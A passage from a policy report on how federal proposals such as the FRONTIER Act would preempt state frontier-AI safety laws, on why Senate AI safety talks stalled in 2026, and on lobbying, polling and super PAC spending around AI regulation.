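- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- outside audits and assessments of that work, including any approval that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model;
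- reports to government about safety incidents.

States could keep general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules for their own use of AI. The sponsors' summary, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. Section 9 also doesn't delay the ban until the new federal rules are ready, so state duties could end well before some of their replacements were in place.

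The wording could be challenged in court on several points. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't "new", because they existed before the federal law. The sponsors clearly meant the clause to cover SB 53, but judges usually start with the text. The clause also refers to any "AI model", while the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. This leaves it unclear whether a state could require safety reports from a developer whose model fell just below 10^26 operations.

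It is also unclear whether FRONTIER would block the proposal to let California cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. FRONTIER doesn't expressly forbid either step, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But a court might still decide that a state shutdown order interfered with the federal emergency procedure. California would also struggle to enforce a cap if it couldn't make developers report what they were doing.

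A floor, like the one in the SAFE AI outline, avoids most of these questions. Trahan's November update to FRONTIER may change its clause too. Small changes in wording matter so much here that nobody can say with confidence how the update would affect a particular state law until the full text is available.

### Three state laws under four proposals

A company might train a frontier model and sell employers across the country a hiring tool that uses it. SB 53 would require the company to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and AB 2013 would require a summary of its training data. In Illinois, an employer that uses the tool would break the law if the results were discriminatory, even if the employer didn't intend it.

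| State law | Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SAFE AI outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (catastrophic risk) | Suspended for ten years | Suspended for three years; similar federal duties | Main duties replaced permanently by federal ones | Stays, alongside federal duties |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Suspended for ten years | Suspended for three years | Stays | Stays |
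| Illinois law on AI in employment | Probably suspended for ten years | Probably stays | Stays | Stays |

The moratorium would have freed the company from all three laws and given the public nothing in return. Illinois's older ban on job discrimination would have survived because it applies to every way of choosing staff, but the rules specific to AI would not have.

Under the June draft, the company would have followed federal rules instead of SB 53 and stopped publishing its training-data summary. The Illinois law would probably have stayed in force because it regulates employers that use AI. If Illinois had required the company to test its model for bias before release, the law would have been much more likely to be overridden.

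FRONTIER would remove less. Its clause covers descriptions of training data only if they relate to catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 is mostly about where data came from and who owns it. FRONTIER would leave the Illinois law untouched. Since the federal clause covers disclosures by the developer, even parts of SB 53 would probably survive, including its protection for employees who report dangers, which FRONTIER lacks.

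With a floor, the company would have to follow federal rules as well as all three state laws, so a floor has little appeal for companies that want a single standard. If federal and state law set different deadlines for the same report, meeting the shorter one would usually satisfy both.

### The price of a deal

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock recounts that Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and that Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight, agreed in return for new federal duties. For many Republicans and companies, preemption is the main reason to accept binding rules. The largest developers already have to comply with California's law, so a federal law that left it in place would give them a second regulator without simplifying their obligations.

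Senate negotiators have considered a similar trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a draft bill that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block dangerous models and override state AI laws. They had published no text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell how many state laws the bill would override.

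The preemption clause that wins these votes also loses others. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Many conservatives believe Washington should leave states alone where it can. Some also trust technology companies less than they trust a Republican legislature in Texas or Utah. Utah Republican Celeste Maloy's SAFE AI outline is evidence that at least one Republican will back federal rules that don't bar stricter state laws.

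On the left, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the June draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to a few enormous companies. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft didn't meet "the enormity of the moment", Bullock reports. Offering preemption didn't win the whole industry's support either. The trade group NetChoice complained that the draft's audits could expose companies' trade secrets.

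### What each camp would lose

A broad moratorium hurts ethics and safety advocates alike, so they fought the 2025 ban together. A narrow ceiling like FRONTIER's divides their interests. It leaves states free to regulate hiring, lending, deepfakes and children's chatbots, so ethics advocates would lose very little immediately. But they have reason to fear that negotiators could widen the clause to win more votes, and that a federal civil rights law for AI could be harder to pass once companies had the national standard they cared about most.

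Safety advocates would lose much more. States are the only American governments that have passed binding safety laws for frontier developers, and advocates saw those laws as a beginning. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, and he called preemption a "generational mistake". His group thinks FRONTIER is better but still objects to its preemption clause. If AI became more dangerous and Congress deadlocked again, a state that wanted stricter audits could not require them.

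Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, takes that danger seriously but thinks some of his allies underrate what federal law could add. State agencies have few experts and limited powers. Illinois gave no agency explicit authority to write detailed audit rules, and developers will pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short framework that describes its precautions in general terms. A federal department could set minimum standards for such frameworks and for audits, and it has far more money and staff than state agencies to enforce them.

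He would therefore accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incidents with strong federal rules on the same subjects. FRONTIER comes close to that. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI cited FRONTIER's narrower preemption as a reason for supporting it.

Whether the exchange is good depends on how the government uses its new powers. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. New York could make up for a passive federal regulator if federal law set only a floor, but FRONTIER's permanent ceiling would prevent that, at least on the three subjects the bill covers. Losing that option is a better reason to object to the July clause than the number of existing laws it would replace.

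### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress has had a very similar dispute over personal data. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect, banned discriminatory uses of it and given people a restricted right to sue. In exchange, it would have overridden most state privacy laws, with a long list of exceptions.

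Both votes against it came from California Democrats, whose state had the country's best-known privacy law. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said in September that the bill didn't guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and the House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

In 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. It, too, combined a national standard with a right to sue. To win over Republicans, its House sponsors removed the civil rights provisions in June, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected to the bill, and the committee cancelled its vote minutes before the meeting was due to start.

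Delay made the problem harder. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the committee voted in 2022, and about 20 did by 2025. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national standard, but it also means more officials and voters want to keep their state's protections. The same could happen with AI legislation, as frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

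The comparison with the privacy bills has limits, because FRONTIER covers a handful of companies and three subjects, whereas those bills would have affected businesses throughout the economy. Its sponsors include a Republican and a Democrat from California, so that state's delegation isn't united against it. It also doesn't give injured people a right to sue developers, and a right to sue was what Republicans most disliked in the privacy bills. Ethics advocates would see that omission as a defect, but FRONTIER doesn't replace the state laws they care about most.

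Congress overrode strict state laws on spam in 2003. California was about to let people sue for up to $1,000 per unwanted email, and the federal CAN-SPAM Act replaced most of that law before it took effect. Companies had an urgent reason to want a national rule, and few legislators were willing to defend spam. No state AI law has yet threatened large developers with comparable costs, so developers can wait for a federal law with better terms.

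### What could settle it

A compromise would have to give companies one set of rules on catastrophic risk without leaving the public dependent on a regulator that might do nothing. FRONTIER could get closer to this if its ban on state rules began only when the matching federal rules were in force. An expiry date on the ban would also help, because companies that wanted to keep a national standard would have to return to Congress every few years, and legislators could demand updated rules as a condition of renewal. Congress might keep renewing the ban, as it did with the internet tax moratorium, but each renewal would require a vote.

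Such a bargain would probably satisfy people who share Bullock's view. It wouldn't satisfy Roy, if he objects to any federal override, or companies that want relief from state laws on hiring and chatbots. To pass it without their support, its sponsors would need enough votes from centrists in both parties.

A Supreme Court decision on whether a state frontier AI law burdens interstate commerce too heavily would change the bargaining over federal preemption. If the court struck the law down, safety advocates would have little left to protect by opposing preemption. If the court upheld it, companies could no longer count on judges to remove state laws and would have to offer Congress stronger federal rules in exchange for preemption. The Minnesota appeal is unlikely to settle the commerce question because xAI's challenge relies on free speech. A free speech ruling could limit what both Congress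 and the states may require without deciding which of them should write the rules.

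## How bills stall in Congress

The most promising attempt to write a federal AI safety law in 2026 took place in the Senate in September. The senators involved had only a few weeks before the midterm elections, and a bill would have needed 60 votes in a chamber with 53 Republicans. They also disagreed about what the law should do, and more time alone wouldn't have settled that.

### The September 2026 talks

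The main negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee approved an earlier AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar in 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress. Aides told Roll Call that the new draft built on that bill.

On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had raised concerns on X the day before. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year but expected "a rocky road ahead".

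Cantwell wasn't part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach and didn't want a weak federal standard to override state laws. In a Senate speech on 15 September, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Her objections mattered because the bill needed at least seven Democratic votes to end debate, even if every Republican supported it, and other Democrats would probably listen to their party's senior member on the committee.

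Republican leaders were also doubtful. Thune told reporters the same day that the bill was the "right approach" but he didn't know whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect any AI bill to be ready for a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. By the next morning, the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

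On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two sides had still not agreed, so any markup (the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it) would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

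### The blocked request on the AI Safety Board

That same day, Democratic senators Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried a faster route, asking the Senate to pass Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent. A Republican objected, so the request failed.

The bill can still pass after the objection, but its supporters now have to use the normal procedure. Senators often make these requests on disputed bills knowing that someone will object, because the objection puts the other party on record. The failed request is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported Warner's bill.

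*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills around the same time, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Republicans were evidently willing to pass a Democrat's technology bill if they didn't object to what it did.

The safety board would have faced trouble in the House too. Speaker Mike Johnson was at the White House on 29 September, where Trump and the technology executives announced their voluntary accord. Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

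### What more time would not have settled

The senators had to decide how much power to give the government. One idea was to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a Senate aide and a lobbyist said in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would give the government much less power than letting it stop a model.

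A law that lets the government stop a model also has to specify whether the Commerce Department or a court decides. The department had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier, so senators had a recent example of how much this choice could matter to a company.

The dispute over preempting state law made this harder. Cantwell's objection depended on how strong the federal standard was, so a stricter bill might have won her support. But each stricter rule risked losing Republicans who wanted a light national standard.

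Neither party had a common position to negotiate from. Touchberry (2026) wrote in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers were "all over the map", even within their own parties. Among Republicans, Josh Hawley wanted mandatory federal testing, while Thom Tillis wanted the industry to design its own rules first and Congress to write some into law. Johnson told reporters that AI companies could "self-regulate". Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

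Democrats were divided too. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although some Democrats disliked her bill because of its preemption clause.

The talks had to stop in late September because of the calendar, but Congress had also failed to pass a law before then. Chuck Schumer, who led a Democratic Senate majority in 2023 and 2024, held nine private forums on AI with executives, researchers and civil rights leaders. He and three colleagues published a plan in May 2024, and committees approved several AI bills that summer. Congress still passed no general AI law. Republicans controlled the House, so Schumer couldn't have passed one with Democratic votes alone.

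### Too many committees, or one too few

No single committee controls AI because it affects so many subjects. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees interstate commerce, science policy and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). But Hawley's testing programme would be in the Energy Department. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Other committees oversee those departments, and the judiciary committees handle most questions of civil rights and liability.

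A broad bill may therefore need the cooperation of several committee chairs, each of whom can delay it or ask for changes. Sponsors can avoid some of this by writing a narrow bill, but one that covers only frontier developers leaves out most of what ethics advocates want.

Some Democratic senators want a select committee on AI, a panel that the Senate creates for one subject. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted Ruben Gallego of Arizona to write to Thune and Schumer, asking them to set one up at the start of the next Congress (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar proposal in late September so that one panel could coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

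After the election, the idea became part of the contest to lead the new Democratic majority. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He suggested a select committee that would work alongside the existing ones and asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

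Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint committee instead, with members from both chambers and both parties. Existing committees would keep overseeing the industry, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to start passing bipartisan bills immediately, including one requiring independent evaluation of the leading AI companies.

Whether either panel would speed up bills depends on its powers. Some select committees can only hold hearings and write reports, so their members have to persuade the ordinary committees to act. An AI panel like that could build expertise but would add another step. One that could send its own bills to the floor would be more useful, but the chairs of existing committees would have to give up some of their authority.

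Congress has put a single committee in charge of a dangerous new technology before. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could write legislation and had sole control of the subject in both chambers. The committee moved bills efficiently, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A single powerful AI committee would give companies one place to concentrate their lobbying.

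### Technical staff

In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff of about 140 had studied technical questions for members. The Government Accountability Office now does some of that work, but members still rely heavily on companies, think tanks and advocacy groups to explain what a proposed rule would do.

Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said at a House subcommittee meeting that he worried AI would outpace legislators. Of setting sensible limits, he said, "I don't have faith in this institution," according to an account republished by Representative Dave Min's office.

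Limited expertise probably slows Congress, but it hasn't stopped members from writing detailed bills. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor of FRONTIER, has a master's degree in AI. The lack of expertise matters more when hundreds of other members have to judge whether a computing threshold or an audit rule makes sense. Experts can estimate how often a safety test will fail, but members still have to decide for themselves how much power the commerce secretary should have.

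### Who controls the schedule

Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. In mid-September, Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their testing bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

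The Kids Online Safety Act shows how much this control matters. The bill would have required social media companies to take reasonable care to protect minors. In July 2024 the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 as part of a larger package. House Republican leaders worried about its effect on free speech and never held a floor vote, so it expired.

House members can force a vote on a bill if 218 of them sign a "discharge petition". In November 2025 they used one to get a vote, which Speaker Mike Johnson had resisted, on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bill then passed the House 427 to 1. But members of the majority party rarely defy their leaders this way, so a petition usually succeeds only when a bill's supporters are exceptionally determined.

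During the September talks, Thune ran the Senate floor, Cruz ran the committee, and both were helping to write the bill. They could have arranged a vote if they had found enough support, so control of the schedule doesn't explain why the talks failed.

### Must-pass bills and the lame-duck session

Because so few bills get their own vote, members try to attach proposals to bills that Congress can't easily let fail, often the annual defence bill. A member who dislikes one section still has to accept or reject the whole bill.

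Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill has worked for AI at least once. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organised federal support for AI research, became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defence bill. It put few demands on private companies and had little organised opposition. The attempt to block state AI laws through the defence bill in late 2025 had many opponents, and leaders dropped it. A few senior members decide what goes into the final text, so a must-pass bill helps most when those members already agree.

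The House and Senate released versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December 2026. The versions still differed in places, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said its text came from negotiations over a bill the committee had approved in June and one the House had passed in July.

The House version also contains a water projects act, a forest management act and a State Department authorisation, which shows how much unrelated law can be attached to a defence bill. Only one section heading in its research title mentions AI, and that section would set up a pilot programme on software that automatically checks the security of data in AI systems (U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). The pilot could help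 the military protect its own systems, but it would not create the general safety rules senators discussed in September.

Members spent much of the session preparing for 2027. In early December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that a new bipartisan AI caucus had formed and that bills on subjects from copyright to "kill switches" were waiting in committee.

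Any of those bills that haven't become law by 3 January will expire. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the federal office that tests AI models a firm basis in law, has already expired once. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, but its sponsors had to reintroduce it in the next Congress, as *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026) announced that February.

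Some proposals will also need new sponsors. Dick Durbin, who co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, and Cynthia Lummis, who wrote the RISE Act, are retiring. Jon Husted, who introduced the CHAT Act, lost his seat.

### The votes needed in 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November. In the new Senate they will have 56 seats, including two independents who caucus with them, to the Republicans' 44. By 5 December they had won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with two still undecided. The table assumes that every seat is filled, every member votes and all Democrats vote together.

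| Step | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| End debate | 60 votes: Democrats need 4 Republicans | No such vote |
| Pass a bill | 51 votes: Democrats can lose 5 of their own | 218 votes: Democrats can lose 42 to 44 of their own |
| Override a veto | 67 votes: Democrats need 11 Republicans | 290 votes: Democrats need 28 to 30 Republicans |

A bill needs 51 votes to pass the Senate because Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, would break a tie against it. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. That looks possible, since Hawley and others have sponsored binding AI bills. Keeping all 56 Democrats may be harder. Some of the new senators come from conservative states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, and each Democrat who votes no would have to be replaced by another Republican.

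The veto is a much bigger obstacle. To override a veto, Democrats would need a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about a sixth of the House's. With 51 votes, the Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule for legislation, but Trump could still veto the bills it passed. Budget bills can already pass the Senate by simple majority, but the president can veto them too. Senate rules also generally keep provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue out of these bills, so most AI safety rules would probably be excluded.

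Democrats could put AI rules into the defence bill and dare Trump to veto it. He vetoed the defence bill that contained the 2020 AI act, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans were willing to defy him over military pay and weapons, but they might be less willing if he vetoed the bill over its AI rules. They could offer to pass it without those rules.

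Congress could also avoid a veto by writing a bill Trump would sign. He has asked for a single national standard, so he would probably require the bill to preempt state laws. Cantwell, who opposes pairing preemption with a weak federal standard, would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee in January. Unless she and Trump agreed, Democrats would need enough Republican votes to override his veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

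### Technology bills that did pass

Congress has passed major technology laws under the same rules. In 2022 it approved the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for American chipmaking, by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House. In 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, as part of a foreign aid package that received 79 votes in the Senate. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with almost no opposition.

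All three laws had features that a general AI law lacks. The CHIPS Act mainly gave companies money, the TikTok law targeted one foreign-owned business, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act targeted conduct nobody wanted to defend. A frontier safety law would impose costs on some of America's most valuable companies to prevent disasters that many members of Congress still doubt will happen.

The 60-vote rule only partly explains why AI bills stall. It gave Cantwell and other Democrats influence over the September bill. But without the rule, Republicans would still have had to agree among themselves, and in 2025 they couldn't hold together a simple majority even for a ban on state AI laws. Senate leaders mostly preferred self-regulation, so the chamber probably would not have produced a strong safety law if a simple majority had been enough.

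Procedure helps a small group block a bill it has doubts about, as House leaders did with the Kids Online Safety Act. But it doesn't explain why those leaders had doubts, or why Johnson thought he could safely leave AI off the House schedule weeks before an election even though most Americans wanted stricter rules.

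## Money, lobbying and public opinion

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but Congress hasn't passed a general law to regulate it. Many campaigners blame the money AI companies spend on lobbyists and elections. Voters' priorities may matter as much, because politicians can safely ignore a popular demand if few people base their vote on it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked about AI in several ways:

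| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% said yes |
| NBC News, March 2026, voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% said yes |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
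| AP-NORC, October 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly |

In November 2026 Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. The title's claim held in all five. The surveys asked different questions, so one loaded question is unlikely to have produced the result.

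The Gallup question is the most informative for lawmakers because it mentioned a tradeoff. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules when no tradeoff was mentioned. Quinnipiac's 73% is weaker evidence of demand for a law, since someone can be somewhat concerned about human survival without wanting Congress to do anything in particular.

Concern about AI crosses party lines. Majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose safety rules over speed in the Gallup survey. The parties differ more on whether they trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans did, but only 36% of Democrats. That gap probably depends partly on which party holds the White House.

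Elected officials also disagree about which rules to write. Democrats sponsor the main bill against algorithmic discrimination, while Republicans have led the effort to override state laws. Members of both parties support limits on children's chatbots. Poll responses to a general question about "regulation" combine supporters of all these policies, so a large majority can favor regulation even if no single bill has majority support.

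### How voters rank AI

Poll respondents can support a policy without giving up anything else they want, but voters have to choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

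A minority can outweigh a majority on an issue if its members are more likely to vote based on it. Suppose 70% of a district's 300,000 voters want an AI law and 30% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents choose a candidate on this issue alone, that makes 4,200 votes for a candidate who supports the law and 4,500 for one who opposes it. A candidate would gain slightly by opposing a law that most of the district wants.

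Gun control is a well-known example of a popular policy failing in Congress. In April 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to extend the checks received only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to base their vote in elections on the issue.

Data centres are the part of the AI industry most likely to change votes. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*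 that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races.

These votes show that people will act on AI when it affects their electricity bills or water. They are much weaker evidence about support for audits of frontier models, because a county can reject a data centre without regulating what anyone does with AI.

### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million in 2025 for lobbying the federal government on AI-related issues, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Companies that specialise in AI models started from a much lower level, but in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, the most either had spent in a quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*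 (2026).

Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, collected the figures for the second quarter:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same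 companies add up to only $4.4 million, so combining the two sets would give a misleading trend.

These totals cover every issue the companies lobby on. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards in the second quarter.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic supports some binding rules and outspent OpenAI in both of the first two quarters of 2026. But Meta alone spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter, and it has usually opposed such rules.

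### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI money in the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future, a political spending network launched in August 2025, wants a single, light national standard for AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races. Half of that went to supporting Republicans, 28% to supporting Democrats, and 22% to opposing Democrats.

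Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, runs its Republican arm. By 22 October its super PACs had spent $23.3 million on 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit behind the network, Public First Action, said in June it had raised more than $80 million, so the network had more money than its super PAC spending suggests.

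In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. Anthropic forbade the nonprofit to use the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, though many journalists had assumed it would pay for election advertising. The nonprofit could still spend the money on advertisements about AI policy. The gift may also have helped its election work indirectly. Elections can't be the main activity of this kind of nonprofit, so a large gift for education lets it spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

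Anthropic's employees gave about $3.2 million directly to the Public First super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei. At least $5.5 million more came from unnamed donors through the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit that keeps its donors secret, so the full cost of either campaign is unknown.

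Meta has concentrated on state races, and most binding AI laws have come from the states. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that a committee backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas. By June Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million in total, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker.

### Alex Bores and other races

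The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's main target.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores; Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
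| South Carolina Senate, general election | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| North Carolina 4th district, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Illinois 2nd district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |

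Leading the Future stopped Bores, but Lasher, who beat him, also supported AI regulation. Bores's defeat may therefore be less of a warning to anyone who writes AI laws. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

It isn't clear that the money caused even that result. Rogelberg reports that observers expected Lasher to win and that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. Calvin told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and Public First's advertising could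 also explain the rise. The same report describes a clearer success in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a supporter of regulation, won his state Senate primary after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

The South Carolina result is also hard to interpret. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", so AI was part of the campaign. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress that day, and Stan reports that most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. The national swing against Republicans could explain Graham's defeat without any backlash against AI.

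Wins can be just as misleading. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups also avoided risk in the autumn. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. By then OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

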